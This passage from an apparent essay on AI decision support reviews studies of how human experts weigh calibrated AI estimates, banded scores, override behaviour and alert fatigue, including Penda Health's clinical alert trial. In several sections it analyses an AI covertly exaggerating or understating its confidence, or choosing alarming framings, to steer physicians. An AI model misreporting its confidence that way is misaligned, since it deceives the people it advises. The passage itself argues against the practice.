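*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimates the size of these effects in an online fact-checking task. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and responded too weakly to the calibrated estimates they saw from GPT-4o. With honest estimates, they were right 73.5 percent of the time. The paper also calculates the best exaggeration for readers who never notice it. The display would show 100 percent for any statement the AI rated at least 75 percent likely to be true, and zero for any it rated at 32 percent or lower.

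Predicted accuracy was 74.7 percent while readers took the exaggerated figures at face value, but 73.3 percent once they had learned what the figures meant. By then, the exaggeration would only deprive them of information. The researchers did not test this on people, and the final loss is small. But the calculation assumes that readers who learn of the exaggeration simply correct for it, and real readers might also stop trusting the system.

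### Predicting the misreading

An exaggerated figure has to match the reader's error, and readers differ greatly. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that their fact-checkers gave the AI's log-odds a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. The ideal weight for each is one. The radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment gave weights of 0.26 and 0.87. With no evidence of their own, a typical fact-checker would therefore read the AI's 90 percent as 85 percent, and a typical radiologist would read it as 64 percent. To correct this, the AI would have to report 94 percent to the fact-checker and 99.98 percent to the radiologist. If the fact-checker saw the figure meant for the radiologist, she would think the AI had less than one chance in 800 of being wrong.

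The fact-checkers' main error was overconfidence in their own evidence. They were wrong about 16 percent of the statements they called certainly true and 29 percent of those they called certainly false. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI's estimate would have added only 0.1. The radiologists had the opposite problem. The researchers hypothesize that this is because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it.

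Raising the AI's figure is a poor remedy for overconfidence, because the right amount of exaggeration depends on what the reader already thinks. Suppose the AI reports 80 percent and the reader's own evidence alone suggests 30. Starting from even odds, an ideal reader would conclude 63 percent. A reader who weighs the evidence as the fact-checkers did would conclude 44, and the AI could bring her to 63 by reporting 91. But if her own evidence had suggested 70 percent, the original report of 80 would already have brought her to 92, slightly above the ideal reader's 90, and a report of 91 would push her to 96.

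The anticoagulant case has the same difficulty. When the AI reports nine extra bleeds per hundred patients, the sceptical physician described earlier believes there will be only two or three, so she wrongly keeps the full dose. To convince her that there will be nine, the AI would have to report about 32, which means stating a 35 percent risk on the full dose instead of 12 percent. She would then cut the dose and prevent about five serious events per hundred patients.

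The physician who knows about the unrecorded clot believes the AI's numbers as stated, and she is right to keep the full dose because she expects it to prevent 14 clots per hundred such patients. If the AI gives her the exaggerated figure of 32, she will cut the dose, and her patients will suffer about five more serious events per hundred. That harm is as large as the benefit of exaggerating to the sceptic. Both physicians would have ordered the full dose after an honest message, so the AI may not be able to tell from their past orders which of them it is advising.

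The adviser would also have to predict what the reader will do after reading the message and before deciding. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50 percent. An exaggerated figure would presumably discourage checking too.

Even honest advice can make an expert's decisions worse. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a rational expert who receives advice and then chooses how much effort to spend gathering further evidence. They prove that advice can make her decisions worse on average when there are three or more possible states of the world, but never when there are only two, such as infected or not. For example, a patient may have a severe illness that needs treatment, a mild one that benefits slightly from it, or a condition that treatment makes worse. The advice can leave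 the physician sure enough to skip a test she would otherwise have ordered, and her decisions can then be worse on average than if she had received no advice. Skipping the test saves her effort, but the worse decision harms the patient.

### When calibrated figures mislead a sensible reader

Despite these difficulties, the plain calibrated figure is not always best, because it sometimes serves even an unbiased reader poorly.

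In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) make a modest assumption about a sensible reader: if she would treat a patient at given levels of her own confidence and the AI's, she would also treat if either level were higher and everything else were the same. They prove that in infinitely many possible situations, every reader who follows this rule does worse than she could, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and her own confidence is a good guide on average.

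A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. An AI estimates the chance of a bacterial infection from blood tests, and a physician forms a suspicion from how ill the patient looks. Of 400 patients, these turn out to be infected:

| | Looks ill | Looks well | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports 60% | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| AI reports 10% | 28 of 100 (28%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
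| All | 48 of 150 (32%) | 42 of 250 (17%) | 90 of 400 |

The AI is calibrated, and patients who look ill are infected more often than those who look well. But among patients with abnormal blood tests the reverse is true, perhaps because a common virus affects the same tests and makes people look very ill. If the physician wants to treat whenever infection is more likely than not, she should treat only the patients who have a 60 percent estimate and look well, which would lead to 60 mistakes, counting both missed infections and needless treatments. A sensible reader who treats those patients will also treat patients with the same estimate who look worse. The fewest mistakes a sensible reader can make is 70.

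Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI's figure separately for each level of the expert's own confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. The AI in the example would report 40 or 80 percent instead of 60, and 28 or 1 percent instead of 10. The physician could then treat everyone above 50 percent and make only 60 mistakes. They call the resulting property *human-alignment*, which means that the true chance never falls when the AI's confidence and the expert's both rise or stay the same. When this holds only approximately, the most that a sensible reader can lose is proportional to the size of the violation.

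Fitting the message to the reader in this way involves no falsehood, because when the AI reports 80 percent, the patient is infected 80 percent of the time. But the AI must know the physician's suspicion before it gives its figure, and the earlier experiments showed that language models tend to copy a clinician's opinion. It would be safer to treat her suspicion as a measured variable, with a record of how such suspicions turned out, but this requires a lot of data about her or physicians like her.

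The theorem shows that such situations exist but not how common they are. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. The player then saw an AI's calibrated chance that the card was red and could revise the guess. Three groups had the same AI but saw differently biased samples of cards. In the worst-aligned group, the true chance of red could be up to 20 percentage points lower in one situation than in another, even though both the player and the AI were at least as confident of red in the first. The largest such gaps in the other two groups were 6 and 10 points.

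When players' first guesses were wrong, those in the better-aligned groups ended on the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's message, because the groups had different evidence. The AI also contradicted first guesses less often in the worst-aligned group, so those players had fewer chances to correct a mistake.

A fourth group provides a better test. Its players saw cards biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's figures to players' own confidence. This reduced the largest reversal from 20 to 12 points and raised the share of better final guesses by about two points. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer recalibration with more data to help more, but the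 benefit so far is small.

### Advice that experts follow only some of the time

An adviser can also change its recommendation instead of its stated confidence. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study what an algorithm should recommend when it knows that people will only sometimes comply. Their model covers a series of decisions, and at each one the expert's behaviour is a mixture:

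what she does = θ × (what the AI recommends) + (1 − θ) × (what she would have done anyway)

Here θ is the adherence level, the share of the time she follows the advice. The model doesn't depend on why she doesn't follow it the rest of the time.

Suppose physicians at a hospital usually give a standard drug, and 80 of 100 patients recover. A stronger drug cures 95 of 100 if the physician adjusts the dose on the third day, but only 50 if she doesn't. Physicians there don't usually make this adjustment. An AI that assumes they will follow its advice exactly will recommend the stronger drug and then the adjustment.

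Now suppose physicians follow each recommendation 60 percent of the time. Of 100 patients, 40 receive the standard drug and 32 of them recover. The other 60 receive the stronger drug. Physicians adjust the dose for 36 of these, of whom about 34 recover, and do not adjust it for the other 24, of whom 12 recover. In total, 78 patients recover, fewer than with no AI. The AI should recommend the stronger drug if adherence is above two-thirds and the standard drug otherwise. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from the recommendations can make the outcome arbitrarily worse than either the algorithm's plan or usual practice.

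This reason for changing the advice applies only when there is a later step. If there is just one decision and the expert follows advice at a fixed rate, the expected result is a weighted average of the outcomes of the recommended act and the expert's usual one, so a better recommendation always improves it. An AI advising on a single anticoagulant order should therefore recommend the better dose, even to a physician who ignores its advice half the time.

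The answer can change if adherence depends on what the AI recommends, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to include this possibility. Suppose the reduced dose avoids nine bleeds per hundred patients, but physicians accept it only 40 percent of the time. An intermediate dose avoids six, and they accept it 80 percent of the time. Leaving clots aside, recommending the intermediate dose avoids more bleeds on average, 4.8 per hundred patients compared with 3.6.

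The AI can allow for the physician's likely behaviour without hiding its own opinion. It can say that it prefers the reduced dose and that the intermediate dose would avoid about six of the nine bleeds. Calling the intermediate dose the best one would be misleading. In the two-drug example, the AI can say that the stronger drug is better only if someone will adjust the dose on day three, which the physician is better placed to know.

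A designer should find out what causes overrides before adjusting to them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of Alibaba's warehouses by Sun and colleagues, in which an algorithm recommended box sizes without considering that some items fold or compress. Some workers used this information, which the algorithm lacked, to pack orders into smaller boxes. Others chose larger boxes, perhaps to save effort. The researchers changed the recommendations for orders that workers were more likely than not to override, which cut overrides by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent.

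### A band or the exact score

Coarsening means reporting a score in a few bands instead of as an exact value. It removes information, so it could never help an ideal reader. Two experiments gave conflicting results on whether it helps real readers.

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each decided on 50 real loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. An AI trained on the lender's repayment records had estimated each applicant's chance of repaying.

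| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The exact score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

The signal at 50 beat the exact score by four points, or 2.9 after adjusting for differences between the applications, and saved about three seconds per decision. The signals at 30 and 70 gave no such benefit, so the advantage depends on where the threshold is set. The AI alone would have been right 82 percent of the time, so even the best display recovered only about a third of the accuracy specialists lost by not simply following the exact score.

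For fact-checking, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that full disclosure of the AI's estimate was the best policy for the statements left to people. They first measured how often 1,501 people classified statements correctly at each level of the estimate. They used the results to calculate which display should work best, then tested five policies on another 2,000 people. When people made every decision, they were right 72.3 percent of the time with the exact estimate and 68.9 percent without it. A three-band signal did about as well, at 72.5 percent.

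The most plausible reason for the disagreement is that the fact-checkers had information the AI lacked, while the loan specialists did not. In the loan experiment, the AI had every detail that the specialists saw, and their impressions added nothing to its score. The fact-checkers could search the web, which the AI could not. When the AI's estimate was 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, the fact-checkers were right 62 percent of the time.

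One loan application can illustrate both results. The AI puts the chance of repayment at 60 percent, and the specialist's own impression puts it at 35. She gives the AI half its proper weight, and approves a loan if she thinks repayment is more likely than not. If she sees the exact score, she estimates a 40 percent chance and refuses. If she learns only that the score is above 50, and that applicants above 50 repay 85 percent of the time on average, she estimates 56 percent and approves, because applicants with higher scores raise that average.

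Whether this is an improvement depends on where her 35 percent came from. If she got it from the application form, which the AI has already used, the right answer is 60 percent and the band has corrected her mistake. If she got it by phoning the applicant's employer, it is independent evidence, so the right answer is 45 percent and the band has led her to approve an applicant she should have refused.

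An additional analysis of the fact-checking data supports this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the display that would make people agree with the AI most often, which is the right goal if people know nothing that the AI doesn't. They found that it was a two-way signal split at about 52 percent, very close to the one that worked for the loan specialists. But the studies also differ in other ways. The loan specialists were professionals, while the fact-checkers were lay people. The loan signal was worded as "yes" or "no", which may have come across as a recommendation, while the fact-checkers saw each band as a percentage. No experiment has varied people's private information while keeping everything else the same.

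For the anticoagulant order, this evidence favours giving exact figures. A physician who expects the full dose to prevent 14 clots per hundred patients needs to weigh that against nine extra bleeds. She can't weigh them if the AI tells her only that the bleeding risk is high.

Coarsening is more attractive when the expert has nothing to add, but letting the AI decide may then be even better. In the fact-checking study, the best policy let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and left the rest to people. Accuracy was 74.9 percent when those people saw the AI's estimates and 74.7 percent when they didn't, so the estimates made almost no difference. Coarsening therefore matters most where the law or an institution requires a human decision, as is often the case in medicine and lending.

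Under-weighting becomes a more serious problem as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web access, the new model was right 86.4 percent of the time on its own. They predict that people who saw its exact estimates and made every decision themselves would be right only 83.0 percent of the time, assuming people responded to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. If that assumption holds, a reader who discounts a strong adviser has more to gain from a changed message than the fact-checkers did.

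Choosing a band for each reader might achieve more than using one band for everyone. Among the loan specialists, men gained 9.5 points from the signal at 50 compared with having no AI, while women gained 2.6. Less experienced specialists were less accurate on their own and gained more. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that giving each specialist the threshold that suited their past decisions would add another 2.5 points and would move 45 percent of specialists away from 50. They haven't tested this. A developer could instead have the system learn such a policy from data.

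### Less confidence as a lesson

An adviser may also care how well the reader will judge later cases without its help. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people learned best from a display that understated the AI's confidence.

Three hundred novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each, then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each, and finally judged 180 without feedback or AI. The AI was about 94 percent accurate, and all the novices knew this. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched its accuracy and were mostly close to zero or 100 percent. The third saw only whether the AI classified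 each cell as a blast.

Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect, while the other groups hardly changed. The novices were far too confident at first, often giving answers near zero or 100 percent even though they were right only about 70 percent of the time. They seem to have learned from the cautious display to make all their answers less extreme. They did not get better at telling which cells were difficult, and they improved no more than the other groups at distinguishing blasts from other cells.

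This finding makes it harder to say which message is best for the reader. The AI would have to overstate its confidence to make a sceptical reader follow good advice today, but it might have to understate that confidence to teach an overconfident reader to judge her own evidence. These aims can conflict in the same person. The fact-checkers, for example, gave the AI too little influence mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. A display that reduced that overconfidence might eventually make them better at using advice, but the experiment didn't test this. It also lasted a single session and used novices on one visual task, so the effect might fade or might not occur in trained physicians.

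*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects the conclusion that an AI should covertly misreport its confidence. It recommends keeping the AI's calibrated probability available and announcing any altered figure that a developer uses for teaching. Nobody has shown that the lesson works when the learner knows that the AI is understating its confidence. A teaching tool could avoid the issue by showing her the calibrated figure next to a separate statement, such as how often she has been right when she said she was 95 percent sure.

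### Whether the reader could know how the AI chose its message

One argument for exaggeration is that honesty depends on the belief a message produces. If a reader always takes 90 percent to mean 75, and 98.8 percent to mean 90, then an adviser whose true figure is 90 can give her the correct belief only by reporting 98.8. On this view, exaggerating to her is like speaking more loudly to someone who is hard of hearing.

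Raising your voice helps a listener even if she knows you are doing it, but exaggerating a figure works only while the physician is unaware of it. Once she knows that 98.8 means 90, she goes back to 75, so the AI could never explain to her why it chose that number. Exaggerating also takes away her choice of how far to trust the system, and she may have had good reason for her discount. The pharmacist and the night team may take the figure literally, and in a later dispute a court may treat it as the AI's real estimate. The published norms of Anthropic and OpenAI already count against overstating confidence, and a predicted gain of about one percentage point, which lasts only while readers are unaware of the exaggeration, is a weak reason to make an exception.

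Choosing which true facts to stress is harder to judge, because every short message leaves something out. The AI can describe the same risk as 12 serious bleeds per hundred patients on the full dose, as nine more per hundred than on the reduced dose, as four times the risk on the reduced dose, or as an 88 percent chance of no serious bleed. All are accurate, but "four times the risk" will alarm many readers more than "nine more per hundred". If the AI chooses the phrase because it alarms her, it is steering her decision without improving her understanding.

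The AI can check a choice about how to present its advice by asking whether telling the physician the reason would spoil the effect. If it puts the old date of the kidney test first, it can explain that physicians often overlook the date. If it leaves the date out because she might use it as a reason to keep the full dose, telling her so would defeat the purpose. The check can miss some self-serving choices, since an adviser could sincerely believe that the alarming phrase is also the clearest. Giving both risks as counts out of a hundred leaves less room for such choices.

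Coarsening passes the check when the adviser announces it openly. The loan specialists knew the threshold and how the AI performed on either side of it, and the signal still worked. When an adviser reports only that a score is above 50, a reader who knows the rule learns less about the applicant but is told nothing false. She can also ask for the exact score. Exaggeration gives her a wrong figure and no sign that a better one exists.

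Coarsening still has a drawback for the people affected. An applicant with a score of 51 looks the same as one with 99, so the specialist can't give the borderline case the extra attention it may deserve. It is also presumptuous for the developer to decide in advance that the specialist is better off without the detail, since she may have private information. Letting her choose would be more respectful. Given the choice at the end of the loan experiment, 69 specialists wanted the exact score, 45 wanted a two-way signal and 35 wanted no AI at all. But about half of those who had done best with a two-way signal asked for the exact score, so letting specialists choose would lose some of the benefit of coarsening.

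The AI could also respond to a sceptical reader by adding a true statement that addresses her doubt. For the physician who thinks the software always exaggerates, it might write: "Of the last 100 patients for whom I estimated a risk of about 12 percent, 12 had a serious bleed." This would not mislead a colleague who already trusts the system, and the physician who knows about the old clot could still weigh it correctly. But it may not change the sceptic's mind. The fact-checkers gave the AI's estimates too little influence even after reading that it was calibrated and answering questions to check that they understood this.

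## Warnings and when to repeat them

A warning is advice that interrupts. A physician can read a line of text beside the order when she likes or ignore it, but a pop-up covers the screen until she responds. Interruptions take time from other work, and a physician who sees too many soon closes them without reading. These are reasons to hesitate before interrupting a sceptical physician when an accurate, well-worded message hasn't changed her mind, and before interrupting her again if she still signs the order.

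### When to interrupt

An AI should warn when the harm it can expect to avert is greater than the cost of warning:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *f*

Here *p* is the chance that the warning is right, *r* is the chance that it changes the decision, and *L* is the harm averted if it does. On the other side, *c* is the harm done by the interruption, and *f* is the harm from later warnings getting less attention because of this one. *L*, *c* and *f* must be in the same unit. *L* is an average, because most patients who get too high a dose never bleed.

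Suppose the AI is 90 percent sure that the full dose of anticoagulant is a mistake. A warning has a 20 percent chance of changing the order, and if the AI is right, the change would avert 100 units of harm. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18 units. If the interruption and lost attention do 5 units of harm, the AI should warn, even though the physician will probably keep her order. The warning would be worth giving if its chance of changing the order were anything above about 5.6 percent.

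The lost attention is easy to underestimate because nobody would notice its effect on any single decision. Suppose one more pop-up lowers the physician's chance of acting on each of the next 50 warnings from 20 to 19.9 percent. If those warnings are like this one, each loses 0.001 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.09 units of benefit, and together they lose 4.5, which is most of the 5 units.

Only decisions that the warning changes should count towards *r*. If a physician was about to correct the dose anyway, her quick agreement adds nothing to the benefit.

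The rule also leaves out the harm done when the physician follows a wrong warning. Suppose she follows wrong warnings as often as right ones, and a wrong change does as much harm as a right one averts. At 90 percent confidence, this harm reduces the benefit from 18 units to 16. At 55 percent, the benefit under the rule is 11 units, which seems to justify a warning, but wrong warnings do 9 units of harm. The net benefit is 2 units, which is too small to justify interrupting her. The AI should instead put its estimate where she can see it.

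### What justifies a second warning

Suppose the physician reads the warning, thinks about it and signs the full dose anyway. Her dissent is some evidence that the AI is wrong, so its confidence might fall from 90 to 70 percent. She is also unlikely to change her mind on seeing the same words again, so *r* might fall to 3 percent. An identical second warning would then be worth 0.7 × 0.03 × 100 = 2.1 units, which is less than the 5 units lost by giving it. The fall in *r* matters most, because the repeat would be worth only 2.7 units even if the AI had kept its confidence at 90 percent.

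Even an identical repeat of the warning would pass the test if changing the order would avert more than about 240 units of harm. But the repeat would still fail to change the order 97 times in 100, so an AI that foresees a disaster should look for something more effective than the same pop-up.

A second warning is easier to justify when something has changed since the first. If an evening blood test shows that the patient's kidney function has worsened, *p* rises, and the physician has a new reason to reconsider. If she adds another drug that promotes bleeding to the order, she has made a new decision with a greater possible harm, and her earlier override doesn't cover it.

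The AI may also have a sign that the first warning went unread, such as a pop-up that the physician closed within half a second. Her override is then weak evidence of her opinion. If she didn't read the first warning, a second one with the same chance of changing the order would be worth 18 units, as the first was. If the AI puts the chance that she didn't read it at *q*, the second warning is worth 18*q* + 2.1(1 − *q*) units. This exceeds 5 when *q* is above about 18 percent, so a moderate suspicion can be enough to justify repeating the warning. The estimate is optimistic, though, because someone who closed one pop-up unread may well close the next. The AI would probably do better to make the second one look different, or to wait until she has finished what she is doing.

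Finally, the second message can be a question, such as "Do you have a reason for the full dose that isn't in the record?" This can draw out information that only the physician has, and if she has no reason, it may make her realise that. Asking the question in the first warning would often be better still, because it would save her an interruption.

An expert's reason for overriding a warning is useful only if it is specific. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a review of alerts about drug interactions, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) found that the most common reasons given for overrides, such as "Will monitor", explained little.

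A better list of override reasons can help the AI decide when to repeat a warning. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode the alert 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared, or 59.6 percent. In 88 percent of the overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. None of these reasons implies that the advice was wrong. If a clinician has said she will repeat the measurement, the AI can remind her when the second reading is also high, because she then has new evidence.

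The same alert had a "remind me next visit" button, which clinicians chose 182 times. A button like this lets the expert decide when to see the warning again, so the repeat probably annoys her less. It also lets her put off the decision, and in 18 of the 182 cases the clinician pressed the button more than once.

### Alert fatigue and override rates

The rule includes *f* because of alert fatigue, the decline in attention to warnings that comes from receiving too many. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number of alerts per encounter rose. False alarms seem especially harmful. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, they can make overriding alerts a habit, so clinicians also miss the alerts that could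 prevent harm.

Prescribers override most alerts about drug interactions. O'Sullivan and colleagues put the average override rate at 79.8 percent, with studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. An earlier analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put it at 90 percent, even though some of the hospitals had already cut the number of alerts considerably.

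Alerts that are overridden this often may still be useful. In the anticoagulant example, a warning that changed only one order in ten would still have a benefit of 9 units, which outweighs its drawback of 5. Prescribers may also be right to override many of the alerts. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, estimates of the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent. With a range that wide, we can infer almost nothing from an override rate alone about how often prescribers misread the alerts.

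It doesn't establish fatigue either. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one reported how it measured alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. Only three reported how often overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues explain why it matters whether clinicians override alerts from fatigue or because they misread them. In one study they discuss, override rates differed a lot between types of alert, whereas a tired clinician would presumably override all types at similarly high rates. Drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, though other types had higher override rates overall. The clinicians may have misread the interaction alerts in particular, underestimating the danger. If so, showing fewer of them might do little good and could leave out some that matter.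 It would be better to make the severity of each interaction clearer.

One recommended test for real fatigue is to look for a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Few studies report enough to apply this test, but *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* comes close. The alert appears when a clinician orders certain common painkillers for a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 percent. The yearly rate stayed between 34 and 40 percent, with no significant change, so clinicians don't seem to have tired of the alert.

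They also overrode 60 percent of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, while the published counts imply a rate of only 4 percent for everyone else. If a patient has already taken the drug without trouble, his physician has some reason to think the alert overstates his risk. Some of these clinicians may also have renewed a familiar prescription out of habit.

It is unproven whether drug interaction alerts make patients healthier, according to *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*. Its search for controlled studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 found only eight that qualified.

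### How AI Consult came to interrupt

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has tried both quiet advice and warnings from a language model. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. The first version of its AI Consult software, from February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. The 1,469 Kenyan records described earlier come from that version.

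Clinicians seemed to like the AI. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that its use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits in eight months, and that 99.5 percent of their ratings were positive. But some clinicians didn't press the button when a case looked familiar, so the AI couldn't catch mistakes they didn't suspect. Clinicians also often did nothing with the advice. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, they left 62 percent of the reviewed records unchanged. In 362 visits, they kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

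The clinicians had good reasons for some of their resistance. In interviews with Obong'o and colleagues, they said that the AI recommended medicines they couldn't get in Kenya, tests that clinics like theirs rarely did, and treatment that departed from the national guidelines. It also mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background and can interrupt the clinician. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe its three tiers in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. A green tick means the AI raised no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert marks a safety-critical problem in a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then leave her plan as it is, so a red alert is weaker than one that blocks an order. Only the red alerts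 are warnings by the definition used here. The yellow tier lets the AI raise lesser problems without interrupting her.

Penda's early tests showed that the timing of a warning matters a lot. The company first considered running the model when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the pharmacy. By then she had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so a correct warning was less likely to change anything. Penda instead ran the model each time she finished part of the record and moved on.

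This created a different problem when, as sometimes happened, a red alert about an earlier step appeared while the clinician was still typing her notes. The software took her click on the alert to mean that the notes were finished, so it ran the model on the half-written text and often produced another red alert. Korom and colleagues call the result a "painful cycle" of inappropriate pop-ups. The engineers caught the problem in testing and stopped clicks on alerts from triggering new checks.

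Penda also decided that missing vital signs deserved a red alert, because a clinician can't safely choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Gaps in the patient's history mostly didn't get one. The AI was often right that something was missing, but clinicians would have had to drastically change how they wrote their notes to avoid the alerts. Penda added the green tick because, in testing, clinicians without it waited to see whether an alert was coming.

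### A month of unheeded alerts, and the coaching that followed

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues analysed nearly 40,000 visits.

This made it possible to compare both groups on what Penda called the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last response on at least one part of the record was red. When a clinician fixes the problem behind a red alert, the software checks the record again and will probably return yellow or green. A visit left in red is therefore one where the AI judged that a serious problem remained.

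At the start, clinicians who saw the alerts and those who didn't both left 35 to 40 percent of visits in red. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower for those who saw them. Penda reviewed the alerts and found most of them sound. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were. The software was also slow when many people used it at once, and the red alerts didn't always appear. Some clinicians wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when it was too late to act on a warning.

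In March Penda began to coach the clinicians who had the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained what the tool did well and badly, and met clinicians each week. In training sessions, senior staff discussed real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Penda also sent each clinician her left-in-red rate and showed her how it compared with her colleagues', which surprised many of them. Penda praised those who did well.

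The rate fell to 20 percent among these clinicians and stayed at about 40 percent in the other group. Physicians also rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In their ratings, clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7 percent fewer treatment errors during the coached period than those without it. In the first month, the differences were only 6.4 and 4.3 percent and could have been due to chance.

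Coaching probably deserves much of the credit, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the technical repairs. During the first month, Penda also cut the software's average response time to under three seconds and adjusted what triggered an alert. No group of clinicians had the repaired software without the coaching. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, paid for the study, and some of its staff co-wrote it.

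The silent group also gives a rough estimate of *r*, because it shows what clinicians do without a warning. In the first month the alerts changed very little, so by the rule most of them weren't worth the interruption. By the end, about half of the visits that would otherwise have ended in red no longer did. Penda achieved this by having people the clinicians knew explain the warnings between patients, when the clinicians had time to listen, instead of showing the same pop-up again.

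The alerts also seem to have taught clinicians to avoid some mistakes before the AI could point them out, a benefit the rule doesn't account for. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent, while it stayed between 45 and 50 percent in the other group. A warning that teaches something reduces the need for later warnings, which makes up for some of the attention it takes.

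However, the interruptions slowed visits down. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, and the difference was largest in visits where the AI ran many times. Clinicians also complained about false alarms. One said the AI gave a red alert for injected drugs even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down.

A target like the left-in-red rate can also mislead, because the AI both gives the warnings and decides whether the clinician has dealt with them. She might clear an alert by adding a sentence to her notes without treating the patient any differently. The ratings by independent physicians provide a partial check. They show how often the physicians found an error in each part of the record, depending on the AI's last response to it:

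| Part of the record | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

A red response was a good sign of an error in diagnosis or treatment, but for tests, physicians found errors about equally often whatever the colour. An adviser with this record should interrupt with concerns about treatment but keep those about tests in the yellow tier. The physicians' ratings are rough, because two who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

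By the end of the study, the 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. This may not be ideal, because some red alerts are wrong, and a clinician with information the system lacks should sometimes leave a visit in red. If her employer ranks her on how rarely she does so, she may follow an alert that she has good reason to reject.

### Two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about patients whose clinicians didn't. Reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had created a new risk. But in six cases, three in each group, they thought its alerts might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. Two of these six patients died, one in each group.

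One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The AI recorded several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. The AI produced several red alerts recommending that the clinician recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen.

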